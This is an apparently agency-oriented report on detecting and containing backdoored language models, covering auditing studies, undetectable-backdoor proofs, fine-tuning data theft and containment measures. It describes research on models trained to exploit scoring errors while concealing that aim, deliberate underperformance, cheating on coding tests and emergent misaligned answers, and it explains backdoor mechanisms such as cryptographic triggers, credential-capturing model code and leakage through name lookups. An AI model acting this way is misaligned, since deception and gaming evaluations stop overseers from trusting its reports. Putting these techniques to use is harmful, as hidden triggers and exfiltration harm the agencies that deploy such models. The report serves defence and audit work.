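Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Individual features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also searched for these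 features using labelled examples, which they had because they already knew the triggers.

One of TrojAI's test teams tried sparse autoencoders on a smaller question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully". The features changed when the trigger was present, but they changed in much the same way for "talkative", a harmless word that was about as common, so the team could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the backdoor.

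### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An agency can compare versions of a model from before and after training to study only what changed. It needs both sets of weights, which it can realistically have for an open-weight model that a contractor has fine-tuned, a supplier's update to an installed model, or the agency's own fine-tuning.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to rank possible triggers using the traces that fine-tuning leaves in the weights. In a test against attackers who had pushed those traces into deeper layers, a simple version that represented each token in isolation ranked the right trigger first in 8 of 12 cases. A version that used each token's average representation in real text ranked it first in all 12, including one where the simple version had ranked it 930th.

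The models in this research are much more heavily poisoned than a real one is likely to be. In the main designs of that study, the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses a test model trained on 2,400 examples, half of which contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoor needed a far smaller share of poisoned data, and nobody has shown that these methods could detect such a small influence.

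Comparison also fails if the earlier version was already compromised. When the coastguard office fine-tunes the supplier's model, the smugglers' backdoor is in both copies, so the comparison mostly misses it. The method could still expose a contractor who slipped poisoned examples into the office's own fine-tuning data.

### Auditing exercises

Some researchers have tested whole investigations, in which auditors use a range of tools to try to work out what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the automatic scoring used during training. For example, the scoring supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. They also trained the model not to admit that it aimed to exploit these errors.

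Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out what it was doing. They used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and failed. With one model and four teams, the exercise can't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, but it is decent evidence for negotiating access to weights and training data. The aim also affected many ordinary answers, which gave the teams far more to notice than a backdoor would.

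In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

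| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write users' messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

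The three best tools did not involve looking inside the model. The second works much like the first step of Microsoft's scanner. It helped most with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, which is the behaviour in the benchmark closest to a backdoor. When asked to write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and this led the agent to identify the hidden behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the less heavily disguised versions. The agent rarely identified it through chat alone.

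Some internal tools did help on the easier models. On a model biased against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts. But the agent often failed to use good evidence. For example, it was shown features about the format of programming-contest problems but did not work out that the model was cheating on coding tests. The honesty adjustment was misleading because it made models confess to faults they did not have.

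Results depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't show how often an agent would report a fault in a clean model, and an agent allowed ten guesses will make many wrong ones. An agency using such an agent should also run it on a model it has good reason to trust, to see how many faults it reports.

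### What mathematics says about undetectable backdoors

Better tools might raise these rates, but not for every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes two main ways to build a backdoor that no practical test can detect, each under its own assumptions.

One method relies on the assumption that nobody can forge a digital signature. The attacker takes a working classifier and adds a hidden signature check. For example, using the toy RSA key from the previous section, with the public numbers 55 and 3, the compromised model could cube the last two digits of a report's reference number, divide by 55 and compare the remainder with the number of containers. If they match, it answers "routine". A report of 7 containers with a reference ending in 28 sets off the backdoor, because 28³ leaves a remainder of 7.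 The smugglers can use their private key to work out the right reference for any number of containers.

With a key this small, testers would trigger the backdoor by luck about once in 55 reports. If the key were full-sized, they would have to forge a digital signature to find a triggering input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient tester who only sends inputs and reads answers could find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even someone who had seen triggering inputs could not make new ones.

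The other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and might notice added components. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple kind of model that passes the input through a large set of random functions and learns only how much weight to give each one. The attacker trains the model correctly on clean data but secretly draws the functions from a rigged distribution. Telling these functions from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. If that problem is infeasible, as the proof assumes, a full copy of the weights and the training data would not help the inspector. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result, under a different assumption, for a small network with one layer of random units.

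The signature construction works for any classifier, so in principle it applies to language models, which can act as classifiers. But the attacker must be able to build extra machinery into the finished model, as a dishonest developer or someone who swaps the weights before signing could. The smugglers can only post web pages, so they have to accept whatever the model learns from them, which Microsoft's experiments suggest is often imprecise. Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built cryptographic triggers into transformers, the type of network behind current language models, by constructing the necessary circuits directly. Even a defender who has the weights cannot set off their backdoor, although the circuits might look odd to an inspector.

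The paper rules out certifying, from questions and answers alone, that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor. It does not show that examining a language model's weights is pointless. Its proof for inspectors with full access relies on random parts that stay fixed during training, so it does not extend to ordinary language models, whose training changes nearly all of their weights.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) addresses the different problem of prompts that get a model to break its rules. Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no fixed set of safeguards can stop all such prompts. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and starts from the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is false for only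 finitely many prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

A program could search every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until a checker accepts a proof that no program shorter than n bits outputs a particular prompt, and then output that prompt. Most of the program stays the same whatever n is, and storing n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million. For a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. If it finished, it would output a prompt that supposedly no program so short could output. So the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

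Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any fixed safeguards, and offers a second version of the argument for models that accept prompts of limited length. The weak point is the step from the mathematics to the safeguards, because the unprovable statement is about how short a program could produce the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that. For example, a filter that rejected every prompt would stop all the forbidden ones, though it would be useless. The theorem also doesn't estimate how common successful prompts are or how hard they would be to find.

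The practical advice is sound even without the theorem. In June 2026, NIST summarised it as searching constantly for new attacks, updating the safeguards when someone finds one, and planning to limit damage and recover quickly. The advice also applies to backdoors, but the proof does not show that planted backdoors are undetectable.

### Who can run each test

| Test | Provider | Government evaluator | Receiving agency |
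|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Yes, throughout development | Yes, with the same tests for every supplier | Yes, with its own documents and software |
| Trigger scans and internal activity | Yes | If the provider shares the weights | With open weights, or with permission to study installed ones |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Yes, at every stage of training | If the provider shares both versions | For its own fine-tuning, for updates it can inspect, and for fine-tuned versions of open models |

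The provider can run every test, but one of its own employees may have planted the backdoor. It also can't reproduce everything its customers do. If the trigger is a folder path or a document marking that exists only on a classified network, the provider may never see the backdoor activate.

A government evaluator can develop expertise that a small office could not afford and compare models from several suppliers. It may also know from intelligence reports which phrases or behaviours to test. Its ability to find hidden behaviour depends on how much access it has to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

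The coastguard office has the most realistic test material, including years of port reports and the folder names its agents open every day. It could run BAIT or Microsoft's scanner on a suitable open-weight model, though a large model would need expensive hardware. Even *AuditBench*'s best tools, which don't examine the weights, require the tester to feed the model raw text, write the start of its reply or have it write the user's side of the conversation. Many online services allow only ordinary chat, but with an installed model the office may control the software that prepares the input. It should therefore ask for this kind of access even if the supplier won't let anyone study the weights.

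## Running the fine-tuning securely

Fine-tuning trains a supplier's weights on an agency's own records, often using the supplier's code. Even if the model passed every test on arrival, it can memorize secrets during this training and later output them to someone who isn't authorized to see them. The training can also change how the model behaves on subjects that the training data never mentioned.

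### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but they were not trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, this was the first known sign that developers of large language models might train on such material.

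The training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of each company's model. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. This trial could show whether training makes a model more useful, but it could show whether the model leaks secrets only if the testers planted fake secrets in the data. It is not public who would own or store the finished weights, which could contain parts of the data.

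Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks but had not published the terms of these agreements. In a letter of 6 July, US senator Warren (2026) asked for the full contracts and details of how the Pentagon compares models. None of the letter's ten questions concerned training on classified data.

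Suitable computing sites may become available. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, described a plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for sensitive intelligence. The machines in such a cloud can usually train models as well as run them. As of early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that a company had trained a language model on classified data.

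The Pentagon's own assessments may arrive late and miss some of these models. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), section 1533 of the defence act created an assessment team whose framework is due in June 2027 and which must assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and a model trained on closely held intelligence might have far fewer users.

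### How a model memorises its training text

Suppose one of the coastguard office's old reports names a harbour pilot who informed on the smugglers. The name is four tokens long, and before fine-tuning the model gives each token a probability of 1%, given the preceding words. The chance of the model writing the whole name is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If training on the report several times raises each probability to 90%, the chance becomes 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Anyone who types the start of that report may then get the pilot's name.

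Researchers have recovered training text from real models in much this way. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing people's names and phone numbers. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got more than 10,000 memorised passages out of ChatGPT for about $200, partly by asking it to repeat one word forever. Larger models tend to memorise more. Models are also much more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in the training data, so the office should remove duplicate reports before training.

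It should also remove names and passwords, but it will miss some. Canadian privacy regulators found in 2026 that OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on conversations that still contained sensitive information after filtering and human review.

The office can measure memorisation by planting canaries, fake secrets that appear nowhere else. It might add an invented informant with a random nine-digit phone number, fine-tune the model, and rank all the possible numbers by the probability that the model gives them. A standard measure, called exposure, is:

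log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits, so the model has memorised it. A rank near 500 million gives an exposure of about 1 bit, which is what chance would produce. In practice, testers estimate the rank from a sample. A low exposure is encouraging, but someone with a better prompt might still extract a real secret.

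### Classifying the weights

An agency should handle a fine-tuned model's weights at the classification of the most sensitive data used to train them, because nobody can show that a given passage is absent from the weights. It should handle intermediate versions, adapters and any log that contains training text the same way. The weights of any model later trained on the tuned model's answers need the same protection, since those answers may include memorised secrets.

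Clearance level alone is not enough to decide who may use the model. Intelligence agencies also divide secrets into compartments, and people see only those they need for their jobs. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an Iraq analyst who should not see reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If one model has been trained on both the Iraq and the China reports, that analyst could ask it for the sources' names. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the same concern about the Pentagon's plan, according to Engadget.

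A tuned model still needs access control even if it has been trained to refuse questions about secrets in its training data. The secrets would still be in the weights, and a user might extract them by rewording the request or supplying the first half of a document. The safe rule is to let people use a tuned model only if they are cleared for everything it was trained on.

Training a separate model for each combination of compartments becomes expensive as the number of compartments grows. An agency with three compartments has seven possible combinations (2³ − 1), and one with ten has 1,023. An agency with ten could not train a model for every combination, so it would have to choose a few groups of users who need the same material and train one for each group.

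### Weights that capture the buyer's data

Models can memorise training data by accident, but an attacker can also design a model to retain the buyer's fine-tuning data. Feng and Tramèr introduced this attack in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024). They altered the weights of small image and text models before release, and later recovered individual fine-tuning examples from the tuned weights.

The trick uses a unit that outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is its input, w its weights and b a trainable bias. When the output is above zero, one training step changes b by some number and w by that number times x. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x.

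Suppose the attacker sets w to (1, 1) and b to −7, and the buyer's data produces the input (3, 5). The unit outputs 1, so training changes it. If the step changes w by (−6, −10) and b by −2, dividing the change in w by the change in b gives (3, 5), which is the buyer's data. Now w is (−5, −9) and b is −9, so the unit outputs zero for any input without negative numbers, and later training does not change the stored copy. The attacker can place many such units in a model, each meant to copy a different example.

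The attacker needs the tuned weights to read the data this way, and those would be hard to get from an isolated network. Using an adapter should also block this version of the attack, because an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged.

A newer attack needs only ordinary access to the tuned model. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues trained models to repeat requests from their fine-tuning data when later given an opening word. They recovered 76.3% of 5,000 requests exactly in a realistic test. On an isolated network, a contractor or disloyal employee with a normal account could extract requests this way.

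### Model code that captures the buyer's data

Some models come with their own Python code, which the buyer's computer runs during training. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such code can steal passwords and keys even if the training machine has no outside connection.

The attacker's code scans the training text for patterns typical of a credential, such as a word like "key" close to an equals sign. For each match, it creates a numbered query and secretly trains the model to answer that query with the credential. It repeats this training many times because the model would otherwise not retain a secret that appears only once. The extra training changes the weights, but the code leaves it out of the loss, the error figure that the buyer sees on screen. Once the agency deploys the model, the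 attacker sends it the numbered queries. Each answer includes a short check code that shows whether the secret is genuine or the model made it up.

Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where they made up about 0.37% of the tokens. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the secrets exactly. The model's performance on its intended task was at most 3% worse than after clean training. With nearly twice as many secrets, recovery fell to 67%, but the attack still recovered 85% from an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of these secrets because it relies on predictable wording, which random keys lack.

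Most of the defences failed:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Four code and file scanners | No alerts |
| 30 code reviews by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol | None identified the attack |
| A filter on the model's answers | Stopped 77% of secrets in plain text, but 6% when the code had disguised them |
| Freezing the last eight layers | 99.8% of secrets still recovered |
| Differential privacy | No secrets recovered |

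Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change a model. The training software caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. A setting called ε determines the strength of the guarantee. Li and colleagues used ε = 4, which means that including one example can make any outcome at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely, apart from a small allowed chance of failure. This theoretical limit is loose, but the setting was enough to stop this attack.

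Differential privacy removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The attacker's code could also detect and disable it, because both run in the same program. Feng and Tramèr found that altered weights can leak nearly as much as the mathematical limit allows, so a loose privacy setting that works against one attack may fail against another. Differential privacy is a useful second layer for a model whose code the agency already trusts.

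A better defence is to refuse the supplier's code. For a common design such as Llama, the coastguard office can load the weights into a widely used implementation that it has checked itself. But Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require their own code. To use one of those, the office would need someone to rewrite the code or trace by hand what it does with the training text.

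The office can also delete credentials before fine-tuning. The attackers' search rules found about 99% of the sensitive items in a collection of real company emails, and a defender could use similar rules to remove them. This works for passwords and card numbers, which have recognisable formats, but not for an informant's name or the date of a raid, which look like any other text.

### Outside adapters, training libraries and the office's own records

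An agency might download an adapter instead of training one. A LoRA adapter represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 needs only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Adapter files are therefore small and easy to share, but they can carry backdoors. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack* (2024), Liu and colleagues trained a malicious adapter once and merged it with useful ones without further training.

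Even if two adapters each passed testing on their own, nobody may have tested them together. Training an adapter is fairly cheap, so an agency that handles secrets has little reason to accept one from an unknown source.

Training libraries need the same scrutiny as model code. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index with the same name as a component used by test versions of PyTorch. For five days, people who installed those versions also got a program that copied files and login keys from their machines. An isolated network would have stopped the upload of stolen files, but a tampered library could still hide secrets in the weights or disable a safeguard. Installing only versions that have been public for a month would have avoided this package. This delays security fixes too, so urgent ones need a quicker review.

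The office's own records can be wrong as well. Scattered labelling mistakes mostly make a model less accurate, but the model learns consistent mistakes as a rule. If one officer marked every report about a particular shipping line "routine" to save time, the tuned model may do the same. A bribed clerk could cause this deliberately by relabelling a few dozen reports. A large archive may not dilute their effect, because the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

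An office can easily carry a backdoor into a new model by training it on the old model's output. Suppose the compromised model sorted last year's reports and nobody checked most of its answers. The archive now contains alarming reports that include the phrase "amended berth note" and are labelled "routine". If the office fine-tunes a clean replacement on that archive, the replacement will learn the smugglers' backdoor. The archive should therefore record whether a person or a model chose each label, and training should use only labels that a person has checked.

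### When narrow training changes general behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on a popular dataset of ordinary instructions. The training rewards only helpful replies, so it does not reinforce refusals. An agency might want fewer refusals in some areas, but it should choose those areas itself and test that the model still refuses harmful requests in the others.

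Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour well beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not warn the user. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave answers they judged misaligned about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. An open-weight Qwen coding model showed a weaker effect, at about 5%.

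The effect vanished when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code was the same. This suggests that the model was learning something about the character of an assistant who would secretly give people bad code.

Later work supports that explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature in GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters, and strengthening or weakening that feature made the model more or less misaligned. Training on incorrect advice about health, law or car repair also produced the effect. Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training on narrow sets of bad advice, and saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. The coastguard's one-word labels are much less expressive than written advice, so nobody knows whether a few hundred false labels would produce the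 same effect.

Betley and colleagues also made a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the trigger was present, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 when it was absent.

The effect is fairly easy to reverse once someone notices it. The OpenAI team restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples. To help prevent the effect, Anthropic researchers developed a way to flag training examples likely to push a model towards an unwanted trait. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training, then removes the instruction afterwards. This makes the model less likely to adopt the behaviour in general, but the behaviour may still appear when a user's request resembles the instruction, so testers should try such requests.

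An agency in a hurry may skip these checks. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Training, or looking documents up

Many agencies could avoid most of these problems by using retrieval-augmented generation instead of training on secrets. Software searches a library for documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model's weights. German describes systems that let each analyst search only the library for that analyst's work and that erase the questions and answers when the session ends. The Iraq analyst's model could not reveal the Chinese sources, because it would never have received those reports.

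| | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Looking documents up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | All the weights | A small added file | Nothing in the model |
| Where secrets can end up | In the new weights | In the adapter | In the library, its index and temporary files |
| Separating users | A full model for each group | An adapter for each group | Permissions on each document |
| Withdrawing a document | Retrain from an earlier version | Retrain the adapter | Delete it from the library and index |
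| Best suited to | Large changes in skill or language | A narrow task or house style | Facts that change or that only some users may see |

Raymond's company prepares documents for systems of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. The security argument is still sound, because separate software checks the user's permissions before anything reaches the model. However, looking up a document doesn't teach the model a skill. If the model cannot interpret a specialised sensor reading, giving it more readings may not help much.

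The office could combine the two methods by training an adapter on port reports with the names removed and letting cleared officers look up the informants' reports. It would still have to inspect the library, because a document can contain a trigger.

### A procedure for the agency's own training

The steps below assume that the office has decided to train an adapter on its isolated network.

1. **Freeze the base model.** Store a copy that nobody can overwrite, start every training run from it, and check it against the hash in the registry each time.
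2. **Settle the code.** Use the office's own reviewed implementation and refuse code that comes with the model. Install libraries from an internal store with recorded hashes, and review any changes offline before they reach the training machine.
3. **Prepare the data.** Remove duplicates, credentials and names the task does not need. Add canaries, including some that look like passwords, since malicious code may ignore everything else.
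4. **Separate the duties.** The people who can change the data should not be able to change the training code or approve the result. A second person should confirm every change to a label, and the system should keep the old one.
5. **Watch the run.** Record how much each layer changes as well as the reported loss. Li and colleagues suggest this as a way to spot hidden training, which also made their runs 13.8% slower. The office needs a run with trusted code for comparison, or it won't know what is normal.
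6. **Keep intermediate versions.** If the office saves 32 and later finds a fault, it can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half remains, and find where the fault appeared in about five tests. This assumes that the fault persisted once it had appeared.
7. **Classify the output.** Mark the adapter, the saved versions and the logs at the level of the training data before anyone copies them.
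8. **Repeat the intake tests.** Run them on the exact combination of files that will go into service, along with tests for memorised canaries, lost refusals and odd answers to unrelated questions. If the office later compresses the model or merges the adapter into it, it should test the new file too.

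## Limiting the harm a compromised model can do

When an agency decides what a model may access, it has to assume that the audits missed something. Isolating the network helps a great deal, because the model then can't download an attacker's program or send files to an outside server. But a trigger can still reach the model, and the model can do several kinds of harm without sending anything outside the network.

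### How a trigger gets in

Isolated networks import material all the time. The smugglers don't need access to the coastguard office's network, because shipping agents file the port reports and the office's own staff transfer them onto it. A trigger can also arrive in imported software. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tested backdoored coding agents by placing the trigger in five widely used open-source code repositories and giving the agents ordinary tasks there.

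An attacker who uses a date as the trigger does not have to deliver it to the model, because every computer has a clock. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, SilentCall, in which agents behaved correctly until a chosen year and then leaked credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

Imported text can also mislead a clean model. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), an insecure instruction raised the proportion of one small IBM model's code that was vulnerable from 3.7% to 86.7%, and a DeepSeek model showed an almost identical increase. The attacks in *NameTrap* (2026) used only misleading names within the code and succeeded 22.3% of the time on average across ten models and three agent programs. An agency should therefore check imported code even if it fully trusts the model.

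### Harm inside the network, and ways out

A coding model could leave a permission check out of an office's patrol-scheduling software. A bribed clerk who already has a login could then read the patrol routes. If the office later installs the same software on an internet-connected machine, outsiders could use the flaw too.

A compromised model can skew an analysis in smugglers' favour by calling an alarming report "routine". Omissions are harder to catch. If the model summarises 30 reports and leaves out one about leaking cylinders, every sentence in the summary may still be true. An officer who checks each sentence against its source will find no mistake, so someone also has to read a sample of the original reports.

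A compromised model can leak data only if there is a route out of the network, and most isolated networks have some. Staff export reports, send files to partner agencies and carry drives between machines. A model could hide a secret in the wording or figures of a document that an officer approves for release. The office should list every permitted transfer and limit which ones can include model-written files.

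Partial isolation can make a system seem safer than it is. Haryati and Zychlinski showed that a model with altered weights could leak a secret from a sandbox that blocked ordinary internet traffic but still allowed name lookups, which turn web names into addresses. They recommend allowing lookups only for approved names, logging them, and planting decoy secrets that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere.

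### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) documents the best-known case of apparently irrelevant words changing the quality of a released model's code. CrowdStrike tested the full open-weight DeepSeek-R1 without the filters on DeepSeek's service. It paired each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts.

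With no added description in the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% contained severe vulnerabilities. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

Each description produced 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 were flawed, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap that large would occur by chance in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times among 120 descriptions. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Effects across three related topics are harder to attribute to chance, but the company did not publish the rates behind them. The Decoder reported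 larger figures from CrowdStrike's earlier tests, in which 23% of standard answers contained flawed code, compared with over 42% for some sensitive projects.

Another model graded the code, and it agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random grading mistakes would tend to hide a real effect, but a grading bias against code that mentioned Tibet could create a false one.

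CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules gave some words negative associations, which then affected its coding, much as narrow training on insecure code can change a model's general behaviour. The Decoder suggests more simply that the training data may contain fewer good programming examples connected with places such as Tibet. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that ordinary grammatical details of a prompt, and their position in it, also significantly affect how often open models write insecure code.

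*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, a researcher in the MATS training programme for AI safety, describes four approaches to replicating CrowdStrike's result. None showed a noticeable difference between sensitive words and a control. The closest copy of the original used 20 tasks with five answers each, or 100 answers per condition. With a sample that small, a real rise in vulnerable answers from 19% to 27% would reach statistical significance little more than a quarter of the time. The grader also judged about 85% of the answers vulnerable even without sensitive words, which left little room for an increase. The failed replication is a reason for caution about CrowdStrike's result, but it does not refute it.

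Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes a related test of newer models in May 2026, which measured how much the vulnerability score changed when the models were told that the code was for the US government. According to Fox News, the score rose 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, with no real change for Kimi K2.5. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model in the test, wrote more secure code when told the same thing.

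Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services, found no backdoors in its study, which it used to call for a ban on Chinese models in government work. It scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, mainly because models refused the others, and it accessed the Chinese models online instead of running them itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence did not support the study's stronger claims and that real government users would be unlikely to write such prompts. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought deliberate triggers implausible and the practical difference probably small. He added that an agent may learn who its user is from a licence notice at the top of a code file, even if no prompt mentions it.

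The office can act without knowing the cause. It can leave its name out of prompts and licence notices where the task doesn't need it, then test the model on the office's code with and without the name. The test needs many answers per condition because the effect is a change in an average.

### Matching security measures to the harm

| Measure | Harm it limits | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
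| Least privilege: giving each tool only the access its task needs | Destructive commands, stolen passwords | Slower agents and more access requests | Bad answers within the permitted task |
| Segmentation: dividing the network into separate zones | Spread to other systems, leaks through transfers | Extra servers and duplicate data | Harm within the zone |
| Independent code review | Flawed code | Skilled staff time | Flaws that reviewers overlook |
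| Logging | Repeated misuse, slow investigations | Storage, and protecting the secrets in the logs | A first attack, unless someone is watching |
| A second model of different ancestry | Wrong labels, skewed analysis | Another model to run and audit, and disagreements to resolve | Flaws that both models share |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Continued use of a bad update | Keeping the old version and its adapters working | A backdoor that was already in the old version |
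| A fresh audit after each update | New flaws | Delay, including for security fixes | Whatever the same tests missed before |

Least privilege and segmentation are usually the most worthwhile defenses because they work even when no one knows the trigger. For instance, an agent that sorts port reports does not need to read the programmers' password files.

If a coding model proposes 200 changes a month and each takes two hours to review properly, the office needs more than two full-time reviewers. Automatic checks reduce this work but can't replace it. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compared static analysis, which looks for risky patterns without running the code, with working exploits on 28,984 AI-written answers. Static analysis missed 40% of the code that an exploit broke and flagged 27% of the code that withstood the exploits. The office should also attack the finished software in a test environment,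 and reviewers should ignore the model's assurances about its code. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 claimed that a payment script with passwords written into it followed PayPal's best practices.

### When two models share the same flaw

A second model is most useful when only the first has the backdoor. Suppose the office runs all 200,000 of its yearly port reports through two models, each of which gets 4% wrong. If each model shares half its mistakes with the other, they disagree on 4% of reports, or 8,000. An officer who spends two minutes on each disagreement needs about 270 hours a year to settle them. Nearly all of the smugglers' 12 reports should be among the 8,000, since a clean model would treat "amended berth note" as ordinary words. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend comparing models, but they warn that the cost may make this impractical for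 lower-risk work.

Different models often make the same unintentional mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models. This overlap also makes a model less reliable at grading another's work, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

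Agreement between models is weak confirmation that a forecast is right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some answers may have been in the training data.

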